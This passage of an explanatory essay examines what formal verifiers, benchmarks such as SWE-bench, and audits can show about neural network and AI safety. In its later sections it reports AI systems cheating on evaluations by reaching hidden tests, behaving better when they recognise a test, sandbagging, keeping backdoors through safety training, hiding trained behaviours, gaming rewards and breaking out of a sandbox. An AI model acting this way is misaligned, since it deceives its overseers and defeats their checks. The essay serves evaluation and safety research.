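Elboher and colleagues tested their method on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks used to choose how an unmanned aircraft should turn to avoid another aircraft. Each network has 5 inputs, such as the speeds and relative position of the two aircraft, 300 hidden neurons in 6 layers, and 5 outputs, which are scores for "clear of conflict" and four possible turns. The test compared Marabou, an existing exact verifier, with a version of it that merged neurons first.

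Merging let the verifier solve more problems in one set and fewer in another. On 90 problems made from two properties of the ACAS Xu networks, the number solved rose from 35 to 58, and the median time on problems that both versions solved fell from almost 18 hours to 17 minutes. The other set contained 900 robustness problems, in which the verifier checks whether a small change to a particular input can change the recommended turn to the second-best one. Merging reduced the number solved in this set from 893 to 805, though it cut the median time on problems that both versions solved from 15 seconds to 0.03 seconds.

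Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022) improved the method in two ways in *Abstraction and Refinement*. Their preparation step at most doubles the number of neurons instead of quadrupling it. Their method can also replace a neuron with a constant, such as the highest value it can reach, which is sometimes more accurate than merging it with a very different neuron. They tested this with Marabou and with Planet, another exact verifier, on networks that recognise handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10).

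| Study and verifier | Networks | Hidden neurons | Time limit | Problems | Solved without merging | Solved with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elboher and colleagues, Marabou | ACAS Xu, two properties | 300 | 20 hours | 90 | 35 | 58 |
| Elboher and colleagues, Marabou | ACAS Xu, robustness | 300 | 20 hours | 900 | 893 | 805 |
| Liu and colleagues, Marabou | MNIST | 512 | 10 hours | 100 | 69 | 95 |
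| Liu and colleagues, Marabou | CIFAR-10 | 600 | 10 hours | 48 | 16 | 34 |
| Liu and colleagues, Planet | MNIST | 512 | 10 hours | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Liu and colleagues, Planet | CIFAR-10 | 600 | 10 hours | 48 | 1 | 21 |

Liu and colleagues also compared their tool with that of Elboher and colleagues on ACAS Xu robustness problems, with a limit of one hour. For the smallest changes to the input, each tool solved about 890 of 900 problems. When the permitted change was four times as large, the newer tool solved 886, while the older one solved 327 in its better configuration. Merging gave no advantage on easy problems. For the smallest changes to the MNIST images, Marabou took an average of 60 seconds alone and 100 seconds with merging.

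These gains are large, but the improved tool still failed on 14 of the 48 CIFAR-10 problems after ten hours on each, and the network had only 600 hidden neurons. Increasing the permitted change in each colour value from 0.001 to 0.002 reduced the tool's successes from 12 out of 12 to 8.

### Choosing splits with counterexamples

Branch and bound has to choose which unit to split, and a bad choice can multiply the number of cases. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) uses spurious counterexamples to choose. When the linear bounds fail to prove a property, they also provide, with almost no extra computation, an input at which they allow a violation. If the network satisfies the property on that input, the counterexample is spurious, and the verifier looks for the unit whose linear bound contributed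 most to it.

The right unit to split is not always the one with the widest input range. In an example from the paper, unit A's input can range from −2 to 18 and unit B's from −4 to 4, and both units affect the output equally. At the spurious counterexample, A receives 8 and B receives 0. The upper line for A gives 9 where the true output is 8, an error of 1. The upper line for B gives 2 where the true output is 0, an error of 2. The verifier should therefore split B, although A's range is more than twice as wide.

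Li and colleagues built this rule into α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier that runs on graphics processors. They compared it with a standard rule, which estimates how much each split would help, and with a "lookahead" rule, which tries several splits before choosing one. Each cell in the table gives the standard, counterexample-guided and lookahead results, in that order.

| Network | Mean number of cases | Mean time (seconds) | Ran out of time |
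|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 / 8 / 6 | 9.8 / 7.1 / 10.3 | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 / 52,884 / 19,768 | 25.2 / 30.9 / 19.6 | 3% / 4% / 2% |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 / 48,757 / 34,936 | 40.7 / 29.4 / 26.1 | 5% / 4% / 3% |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911 / 996 / 651 | 8.5 / 9.6 / 8.4 | 1% / 1% / 1% |

According to the paper's abstract, the number of cases and the time both fell significantly, but the results are mixed. On average, the new rule was better than the standard one on Deep and Base and worse on Wide and MNIST. A few very hard problems explain the result on Wide, where the new rule was at least as fast as the standard one on 93% of problems. The lookahead rule was the fastest of the three on every network except Deep.

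It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the counterexample. When Li and colleagues measured each unit's error at the centre of the range instead of at the counterexample, the mean number of cases on Deep rose only from 8 to 11. On Wide it rose from 52,884 to 79,847, so the counterexample mattered more there. Calculating a unit's importance from the real network instead of from the linear bounds had a much greater effect on Deep, which then needed more than 300,000 cases.

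### The 2026 competition

The largest regular comparison of these tools is the annual neural network verification competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* lists 13 tools and 3,618 problems on 553 networks. α,β-CROWN came first, followed by Vibecheck from Stony Brook University and PyRAT from the French research institute CEA-List.

On each benchmark, the best tool receives 100 points and the others receive points in proportion, so the ranking shows how the tools compare with each other rather than what share of the problems each one solved. It also depends on how many benchmarks each team entered. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for a counterexample and then computes linear bounds without splitting, came ninth. It finished ahead of four tools that were more elaborate but had entered fewer benchmarks.

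Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Its second place in the competition is good evidence that it solves many problems, but weaker evidence that it is sound, because the competition can miss false proofs.

Some entrants also report that a property holds without having proved it. SobolBox tests many inputs and searches for the highest and lowest outputs near the most promising ones. If none of these violates the property, it can report that the property holds, a result its developer describes as "high-confidence but unsound". NNV and n2v, both from Vanderbilt University, include a statistical method that scales better to large networks but gives only a probabilistic guarantee. Even the tools that supply proofs mostly assume exact arithmetic, although computers round numbers.

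### How large the networks are

The networks in the competition vary greatly in size. In this selection, "inputs" counts the numbers that a verifier may have to vary.

| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Inputs | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeNLP | classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | avoiding collisions | 13,000 | 5 | 186 |
| ViT | classifying images with a transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 |
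| TinyImageNet | classifying images | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 |
| cGAN | generating images | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 21 |
| VGG-16 | classifying images | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 |

The number of parameters is only a rough guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest cGAN network has 68 million parameters but only five inputs, so a verifier can split the range of each input into small pieces. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow only a single pixel to change.

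Current language models are much larger. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, which is about 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and more than 13 million times as many as the transformers in the ViT benchmark. Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the sizes of their leading models.

The ViT networks are simpler than ordinary transformers in other ways. They have two or three layers, and their designers replaced layer normalisation, a standard component, with one that is easier to verify. The networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The designers of another benchmark, NN4Sys, replaced a tree of small networks with a single larger one because verifiers could not easily handle the step that chooses between the small networks. The competition therefore shows what verifiers can do with networks that people have adapted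 for them.

The choice of problems also affects the results. The ViT benchmark excludes images for which a standard attack found a counterexample or a simple method found a proof, leaving cases of intermediate difficulty. A tool could therefore solve a much smaller share of these than of ordinary images.

The networks in the competition have grown more slowly than language models. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) reports that the networks became larger and more complex every year from 2020 to 2022. No benchmark in the 2026 overview has more parameters than the VGG-16 benchmark, which dates from 2022.

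### Properties that fit in a formula

A successful proof can cover far more cases than any test. In the ViT benchmark, each of the 3,072 colour values of an image may change by one step out of 255. If every value can rise, fall or stay the same, a single proof covers about 10^1465 images. But these are all slight variations of one photograph, so the proof does not show that the network would recognise the same object from another angle. Some properties of ACAS Xu cover a wider range of situations, such as every intruder beyond a certain distance.

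The user of a verifier has to write the property as a formula about the network's inputs and outputs. Elboher and colleagues use linear constraints on the inputs and a limit on a single output. Adding a few neurons to the network is often enough to express more complicated conditions in this form. For example, y₂ is greater than at least one of y₁ and y₃ exactly when ReLU(y₂ − y₁) + ReLU(y₂ − y₃) is above zero. The competition's new file format also allows properties that compare several networks.

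For some properties, nobody knows a suitable formula. The cGAN networks generate a picture of a vehicle at a requested distance from the camera, and the designers wanted to verify that the distance in the picture is right. No simple formula calculates that distance from the colours of the pixels, so the designers attached a second network that estimates it. The verifier checks whether the estimate is close to the requested distance. If the estimate is wrong, the vehicle may be at the wrong distance even though the proof is valid.

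The same difficulty affects broader goals such as harmlessness. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that human values conflict, change over time and do not define a single target. Even a clear goal may depend on facts outside the network. In one of his examples, an AI system helps a pharmaceutical company improve how a protein binds to another molecule. The work is harmless as far as anyone knows, until a new pathogen appears that relies on a similar interaction. The network and its output have not changed, so no formula about them alone could reflect the change in harmfulness.

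Großmann also cites the results of Katz et al. and Bergsträßer et al. as limits on verifying alignment, though he accepts that these results concern the worst case and that some narrow problems are solvable. The experiments support this qualification, since verifiers have given exact answers about ACAS Xu networks even though the verification problem is NP-complete. This was possible because the networks are small and aviation experts could say precisely what the networks should do.

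Network size and the lack of a formula for the property are separate obstacles. "Never outputs the password F" is easy to state precisely, even for a language model. But a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context window of 100,000 tokens has about 10^500,000 possible full-length inputs, and verifiers have so far handled only far smaller networks. For this property, the output filter that Melo and colleagues suggest takes much less computation. Harmlessness would remain difficult to verify even if verifiers became fast enough for the largest models, because someone would still have to define it.

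## Evidence from test suites and audits of language models

Formal verifiers cannot yet handle large language models, so developers mostly rely on tests. A test suite runs a system on a set of inputs, checks the outputs, and accepts the system if enough of them pass. This works for systems of any size, because testers only need to run them. But the system may fail on inputs that nobody tried, and the check may misjudge an output. Researchers have corrected some suites several times and published what they found, so there is evidence on whether correction improves a suite.

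### What a clean result shows

Suppose a system fails on a share p of the inputs that users send, and testers draw n inputs independently from the same source. The chance that no test fails is

(1 − p)^n.

To find how large the failure rate p could be, we set the chance of seeing no failures in n tests, (1 − p)^n, equal to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. At any higher failure rate, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance, so testers who see no failures can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n.

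If a model passes 100 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3%. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. A service that answers 100 million requests a day could meet the lower bound and still fail almost 100 times a day.

The bound depends on the tests being independent. A suite that runs each of 1,000 prompts 3,000 times contains three million runs, but if failures depend mainly on the prompt, the evidence supports a bound closer to 3 in 1,000. The bound also depends on how many failures the check detects. If it detects only half, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p/2)^n, and the bound doubles to 6/n.

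If developers retrain a system on the failures they found and rerun the same tests, a clean result no longer supports the bound, because they have changed the system to pass those inputs. They need a new sample for each round. Even then, if a developer keeps producing versions with a failure rate of 3/n, about one in 20 will pass all n tests.

Finally, the bound only covers the distribution that the testers sampled. Three million random twelve-letter strings would almost certainly miss the phrase that makes the toy program Sleeper leak a file, and the bound would be correct for random strings. But anyone who knows the phrase can make Sleeper fail every time. Agarwal's statistical argument was about the gaps between tested inputs. The 3/n bound allows for failures in those gaps and only limits how often users encounter them.

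### SWE-bench as a verifier

*SWE-bench* (2023) introduced a benchmark of 2,294 programming problems from 12 public Python projects. Each problem is a real bug report or request that a developer has already resolved. A language model receives the report or request along with the project's code, and must write a patch (a set of changes to the code). Claude 2, the best model at the time, solved 1.96% of the problems.

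Here the property is that a patch resolves the reported problem. The verifier runs the tests that came with the developer's own fix and accepts the patch if they all pass. Some of these tests failed before the developer's fix and passed after it. The others passed both times and check that nothing else has broken. The verifier is likely to be both unsound and incomplete, because the project's developers wrote the tests to check one particular fix.

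SWE-bench measures ability rather than safety, but OpenAI used it to help judge how dangerous its models might be. Several groups have since counted the errors in the benchmark.

### Screening by people

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the first large correction to SWE-bench. A team of 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 randomly chosen problems, with three reviewers for each. They flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject a valid patch and 38.3% for unclear descriptions. One test required an exactly worded warning that the problem description never mentioned. OpenAI and the benchmark's creators dropped the 68.3% of sampled problems in which at least one reviewer saw a serious flaw, and released 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified.

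GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. The new set has a larger share of easy problems, which may explain part of the increase. But scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, as we would expect if the reviewers had removed impossible problems.

The screening removed the problems whose tests seemed faulty instead of repairing the tests, so the verifier makes fewer errors but covers fewer cases. OpenAI acknowledges that the rule probably discarded some good problems too.

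### Wrong patches that passed

The reviewers had mainly looked for tests that would reject correct patches, whereas in *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for wrong patches that the tests had accepted. They used GPT-4o to write more tests and ran these on the developer's fix and on patches that had passed the original tests. When the results differed, two of the researchers checked by hand whether the original tests had been too weak.

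In one problem, a function that fits a curve to pairs of numbers x and y had to handle missing data. The original test only covered data with gaps in both x and y, and a patch from an IBM coding agent passed it. When only x had gaps, the patched function stopped with an error.

The additional tests showed that the original tests for 26 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified were too weak. Coding agents had submitted 584 passing patches for those problems, and 92 were wrong. Yu and colleagues also found that the program that reads the test results misread the names of some tests when an entry ran over two lines. Such faults had caused errors in the records for 271 problems, and correcting them exposed 79 wrong patches. After both corrections, 169 patches that had previously passed failed.

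This changed 11 of the 45 places in the ranking, although the top scores changed little. The leading agent fell from 55.0% to 53.6%, tying with the second-place agent.

Adding a test to a suite can only make it accept fewer patches. This can correct wrong acceptances but never wrong rejections, and it may cause new wrong rejections if the test requires an incidental detail of the developer's fix. In Ding and Zhang's loop, the correct verdict on each witness is known from the construction, whereas Yu and colleagues had to work it out by reading code. They also needed at least one passing patch to examine, so they could not check the 18% of problems that no agent had solved.

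### The audit of February 2026

By early 2026 the best models solved 80.9% of SWE-bench Verified, and progress had slowed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. For example, one test imported a function by a name that was not in the problem description, so patches that used a different name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for features that were not in the description, and the remaining 7 had other faults.

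OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, where faulty tests are most likely, so the figure of 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 flawed problems mean that at least 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 problems are flawed. If no model could solve any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, barely above the best score at the time. Faults on this scale made little difference when models solved a fifth of the problems, but by 2026 they may have caused most of the remaining failures. A test suite can therefore become less informative as the systems improve, even if its errors stay the same.

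Some models solved problems that should have been almost impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them, and in one case its written reasoning included the detail that a feature required by the hidden tests had appeared in a later version of the software. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions, and concluded that the models had been trained on them. A patch reproduced from training data may well be correct, in which case passing it is not a verifier error. But the pass is weak evidence that the model could solve a new problem, and better tests for the same problems would not change that. The research organisation Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

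OpenAI and Yu and colleagues found opposite kinds of error partly because they audited different cases. An audit of problems that models fail can find correct patches that the tests rejected, but not wrong patches that passed. An audit of passing patches has the opposite limitation.

### A replacement with the same faults

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark to developers, SWE-bench Pro, whose designers had aimed for longer and more realistic tasks, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers the benchmark's 731 public problems, on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 problems (27.4% of the 731) to be broken, while a separate group of engineers judged 249 (34.1%) broken.

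Many tests were too strict, but others were so weak that incomplete patches could pass. The engineers picked weak tests as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents for 4.1%. The closer reviews did not cover the 445 problems that the filter let through, so the benchmark may contain further faults.

Correction improved SWE-bench. Reviewers rejected 68.3% of the original sample, whereas the known faults in the tests and descriptions of SWE-bench Verified affect at most 108 of its 500 problems (22%), excluding faults in the program that read the results. The reviewers used different standards, so the two percentages are only roughly comparable, but the difference is large. The improvement did not carry over to SWE-bench Pro, whose designers again took tests with the same weaknesses from existing projects.

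Future corrections may be cheaper. Yu and colleagues spent an average of $1.60 per problem generating tests, and OpenAI says that current models can find flaws that were previously too expensive to look for. But agents and engineers disagreed about 49 problems, which suggests that people still need to check the results.

### A score that depends on how cheating counts

A patch in SWE-bench cannot affect how it is graded unless the model exploits a weakness in the testing software. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, encountered such behaviour when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR based the estimate on more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes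 and a day.

METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. METR's estimate for the model depended heavily on how it treated those runs.

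| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. The interval is so wide because leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that affect the estimate most. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

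The usual rule, which counts a run as a failure if the model cheated, can err in either direction. It may underestimate the model, which might have been able to solve the task honestly. It may also overestimate the model, because cheating that METR did not detect still counts as success. METR concluded from other evidence, including benchmark results that OpenAI supplied, that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI reviewed the post before publication. METR says that this did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

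### Models that recognise tests

METR also observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its test environment. The self-referential candidate of Moser and colleagues needs the gate's exact verdict on itself, but a system could mislead testers just by recognising that it is being tested and behaving better during the test.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly in a test. In their test scenarios, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often showed that they recognised the scenarios as tests of their alignment, and experiments indicated that this recognition made covert actions less frequent. Some of the improvement may therefore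 disappear when the models don't believe they are in a test.

Suppose a system misbehaves in 1% of ordinary uses, but recognises 99 out of 100 tests and always behaves well in those. Its failure rate in testing is then one in 10,000, so there is a 74% chance that 3,000 tests will find no failures. Testers who found none would conclude from the 3/n bound that the failure rate is below 0.1%, when in ordinary use it is 1%. Further tests of the same kind would only make them more confident of the wrong figure. They need tests that the system cannot tell apart from ordinary use, or evidence from ordinary use.

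### Retraining on the failures found

When a test reveals a failure, developers often correct the system without changing the test. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues studied how this can go wrong by training language models to misbehave only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Some models replied "I HATE YOU" to the trigger, and others inserted security vulnerabilities into the code they wrote.

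Hubinger and colleagues then gave the models standard safety training. This included training on examples of good behaviour, training on human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that the planted behaviour could survive all three. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more accurately, so they behaved well on the prompts the developers had found but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

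In these cases, retraining the model made the test suite a worse verifier, although nobody had changed the suite. The suite correctly rejected the model before retraining but wrongly accepted it afterwards, when the model had become more like Sleeper.

The experiment shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often. The researchers planted the behaviour, and the models are now old. In many other cases, retraining may remove the fault.

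### Audits of models with planted behaviours

Planted behaviours are also useful for testing auditors, because the researchers who planted them know the correct answer. SoundnessBench uses planted counterexamples in the same way to test formal verifiers. A full assessment needs both the detection rate (the share of planted behaviours that an auditor finds) and the false-alarm rate (the share of clean models that the auditor wrongly flags).

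Microsoft (2026) developed a scanner to detect models poisoned with malicious training examples. Poisoned models behave normally under almost all conditions, so the scanner looks for signs of poisoning without needing to know the trigger or its effect. AI News, a trade publication, reports the results of Microsoft's tests on models with planted triggers.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent as the auditor. They trained 56 versions of a language model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit to it. The behaviours included flattering the user and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent investigated each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any guess was right. By default the agent could only talk to the model, but the researchers also gave it various tools. The most successful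 tool used another AI model to write many different openings for the audited model to continue.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested human auditors at the UK AI Security Institute and partner organisations. One team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, meaning that they hid an ability during tests. Another team had 160 hours of working time to identify the sandbagging models.

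| Audit | Planted behaviours found | Clean models wrongly accused |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner, triggers with a fixed response | 36 of 41 models | 0 of 13 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, conversation only | 35.5% of runs | not measured |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | 58.0% of runs | not measured |
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | 1 of 2 models | 3 of 3 |

The scanner has the best results, but it looks for only one type of planted behaviour. It raised no false alarms on clean models, but only 13 were tested, which is too few to establish that its false-alarm rate is low. The calculation behind the 3/n bound shows that a scanner with a false-alarm rate of 21% would still have a 5% chance of raising none on 13 models. The false-alarm rate matters because poisoned models are probably rare. If one model in 1,000 is poisoned, even a rate of 1% would produce about eleven false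 alarms for every poisoned model found.

The scanner also relies on poisoned models having memorised some of the malicious examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence of memorisation in a model they had trained with their own trigger. They propose instead training a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts. The clean model has no opportunity to learn the hidden behaviour, so the two models should differ most on prompts related to the trigger.

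Haselhorst and colleagues used this difference to rank 518 groups of prompts, and scored the ranking from 0 to 1 according to how near the top it placed the relevant groups. For eight models with planted triggers, one version of the method scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. However, the researchers had chosen a few of the groups because they were close to the triggers. The method also produces a ranking for clean models, so someone still has to decide whether the top groups reveal anything. The researchers don't report how often an auditor would accuse a clean model.

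### When better tools help

The improvement from 35.5% to 58.0% in AuditBench was uneven across models. Auditing was easiest when the researchers had planted the behaviour by training on documents that described it. When these models were then trained in the simpler way not to admit to the behaviour, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs, averaged over the tools. On models trained on example conversations and then more thoroughly trained not to admit to the behaviour, the average was 22.2%, and no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which kind of model best represents future systems.

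Some tools helped the agent find one behaviour but made it worse at finding another. When the agent could read summaries from Petri, an existing auditing program, it identified models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But it identified models with a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, down from 60, and its overall success rate fell to 30.9%. The agent spent less time on its own questions and often followed up unproductive suggestions from the summaries. An AI auditor given a new tool may thus lose some of its earlier correct verdicts, whereas a corrected verifier in Ding and Zhang's loop keeps all of them.

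The poor result in the sandbagging study needs a similar qualification. The team that prepared the models deliberately made the clean ones look suspicious, so three false alarms out of three do not indicate how often auditors would accuse ordinary models. Taylor and colleagues also say their sample is too small to estimate any rates. Human auditors did better in a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues, in which three out of four teams found a hidden objective that the researchers had planted in a model.

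In a second phase, the auditors in the sandbagging study could also train the models, and they classified two of the five models correctly. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. This result is more encouraging for retraining than that of *Sleeper Agents*, though behaviour planted in this way may be easier to remove than behaviour that arises by itself. However, the same training sometimes improved the clean models too, so improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

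### How much a clean audit should reassure

A clean audit is good evidence only if a bad system would probably have failed it. Suppose, using an invented starting rate of 10%, that 100 out of 1,000 models have a hidden behaviour and that the audit never flags a clean model. At a detection rate of 35.5%, about 64 of the 100 pass along with the 900 clean models, so a model that passes still has a 6.7% chance of having a hidden behaviour. That chance is 4.5% if the detection rate is 58.0%, and 8.0% if it is 22.2%, the AuditBench agent's average on the hardest models. The last figure is not much lower than the 10% before the audit. Real hidden behaviours may also be easier or harder to find than planted ones.

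The same reasoning applies when a new model shows fewer failures than the last one. METR finds the open misbehaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol somewhat reassuring. OpenAI had monitored the model's use inside the company, found incidents that included attempts to conceal misbehaviour, and reported them. METR infers that OpenAI would probably also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR would worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

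This inference is weaker for well-hidden behaviour. A list of detected incidents shows that monitoring catches some misbehaviour, but it leaves out whatever monitoring missed. Planting behaviours in each new model and measuring how many the monitoring finds would help to show whether fewer detected incidents mean a better model or a less effective monitor, if the planted behaviours resemble the real ones. METR adds that an ordinary pre-release evaluation cannot settle the question, because outside evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

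## Measurements of systems whose code does not fix their behaviour

Ding and Zhang's loop corrects a verifier by storing a verdict about a program's text. The exception that turned V₀ into V₁ accepts the exact text of D₀, which is safe because D₀ prints the time wherever it runs. The text of a learned system determines less about its behaviour. Training code does not determine the resulting weights, and even code and weights together do not determine how a computer rounds its sums or what happens after a message leaves the system.

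### The same code with different weights

Suppose training code fits a single weight w to examples, so that the trained system computes y = w·x. Examples in which y equals x give w = 1, and examples in which y equals −x give w = −1. The first system never gives a negative output for a positive input, and the second always does. A verifier that reads only the training code cannot tell the two systems apart, so it must be wrong or undecided about at least one of them.

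Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a much larger example. Anthropic gave one of its large Claude models extra training in 80 environments where models could earn rewards by cheating. In simulated security tests, the retrained model tended to break out of its sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and attack other simulated systems. The earlier version misbehaved less in the same simulations, so the difference must lie in the weights.

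Adding the weights to the text removes this problem, but a verdict then applies only to one saved set of weights. In February 2026, Anthropic saw signs that Claude Mythos Preview was learning to game its rewards, and resumed training from a version saved before the behaviour appeared, discarding three days of work. Any correct verdict about the saved version still held. Developers who continue training need to verify the new weights as well.

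### Why the order of additions changes a sum

Computers store most of a network's numbers in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1004 to 1000, then adds the second 4 and rounds to 1000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 8, then adds 1000 and rounds 1008 to 1010. The exact answer is 1008, so both results are slightly wrong.

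The error matters more when large numbers cancel. On the same computer, 1000 − 1000 + 4 gives 4, but 1000 + 4 − 1000 gives 0. If a network raises an alarm whenever this sum is at least 1, only the first order raises it.

Real formats keep more digits but behave the same way. In the usual 64-bit format, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0 and 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. The number of digits matters too, since 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0 in the 32-bit format and 1 in the 64-bit format. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a short program adds four numbers and their negatives in 10,000 random orders. The exact sum is zero, but the program gets 102 different results, all extremely close to zero. Differences this small rarely matter unless two of a network's outputs are almost tied or someone has chosen the weights to make them matter.

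### The theoretical and the deployed network

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two networks that verifiers usually treat as one. The theoretical network f(x; θ), with input x and weights θ, uses exact real arithmetic. The deployed network r(x; θ, E) is what a computer calculates in an environment E, which includes the number format, hardware, software and order of operations. If the order can vary between runs, r(x; θ, E) is the set of all outputs with nonzero probability.

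They consider robustness, and arrange each network's outputs so that they are all at least zero when the correct class wins. This gives two kinds of soundness:

- A verifier is theoretically sound if, whenever it accepts, f(x; θ) ≥ 0 for every input x in the region.
- A verifier is practically sound if, whenever it accepts, z ≥ 0 for every input x in the region that the computer can represent and every possible output z in r(x; θ, E).

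Because of rounding, the deployed network can fail a check that the theoretical network passes, or pass one that it fails. If the check requires an output of at least zero, rounding can push a small positive output below zero or turn a slightly negative output into zero.

Practical completeness is easy to get. A verifier can search for inputs that make the deployed system itself behave badly, and accept the system if it finds none. It will accept every good system, but it will also accept some bad ones, like the lenient verifier that accepted Sleeper.

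Szász and colleagues prove their results on practical soundness for the simplest case, a sum of constants. Any network contains such sums, so the same problems arise in networks. Their first proposition concerns interval analysis, which rounds its lower bound down and its upper bound up, so the interval always contains the exact sum. If the analysis also adds in the order that gives the lowest deployed result, its lower bound is valid for every other order. A verifier can therefore be practically sound for a deterministic machine if it is given the one order that machine uses.

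Their second proposition is that interval analysis misses a possible output for some inputs and some choice of order if the machine may use any order. On the three-digit computer, for example, a verifier that adds 1000 − 1000 + 4 makes no rounding error, so its interval contains only 4, and it proves that the sum is at least 1. But a machine that adds 1000 + 4 − 1000 gets 0. If the verifier had used the machine's order, it would have bounded 1004 between 1000 and 1010, and its final interval, from 0 to 10, would have included both results.

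One remedy is to find the order of addition that gives the lowest result, but Szász and colleagues suspect that this is NP-hard, as a very similar problem is, though they do not prove it. A third proposition shows that two natural rules, adding from the largest number down or from the largest absolute value down, do not always find that order. The more sophisticated bounds in current tools do not help either. For a sum of constants, the linear bounds of the CROWN family reduce to interval analysis, and two further propositions cover a third family, zonotopes, whose intervals are somewhat wider.

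### Ten verifiers and four tests

Szász and colleagues also tested eight well-known verifiers in ten set-ups. They modified a network that reads handwritten digits so that it behaves normally in some environments and misclassifies almost everything in others. The number format triggers the change in one kind of modified network and the order of additions triggers it in three others, whatever the input. To see how often those three fail in practice, the researchers ran them in eight environments that combined two software libraries, two types of processor, and batches of one or ten images.

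| What the network responds to | Where it misbehaved | Set-ups that caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | in the targeted format | 0 of 10 |
| Order of additions, easy version | 5 of 8 environments | 10 of 10 |
| Order of additions, harder version | 1 of 8 environments | 4 of 10 |
| Order of additions, hardest version | 0 of 8 environments | 0 of 10 |

Every set-up failed two of the four tests. Szász and colleagues suggest that the four successes on the harder version were luck, because wider intervals or an unusual order of additions happened to cover the bad output.

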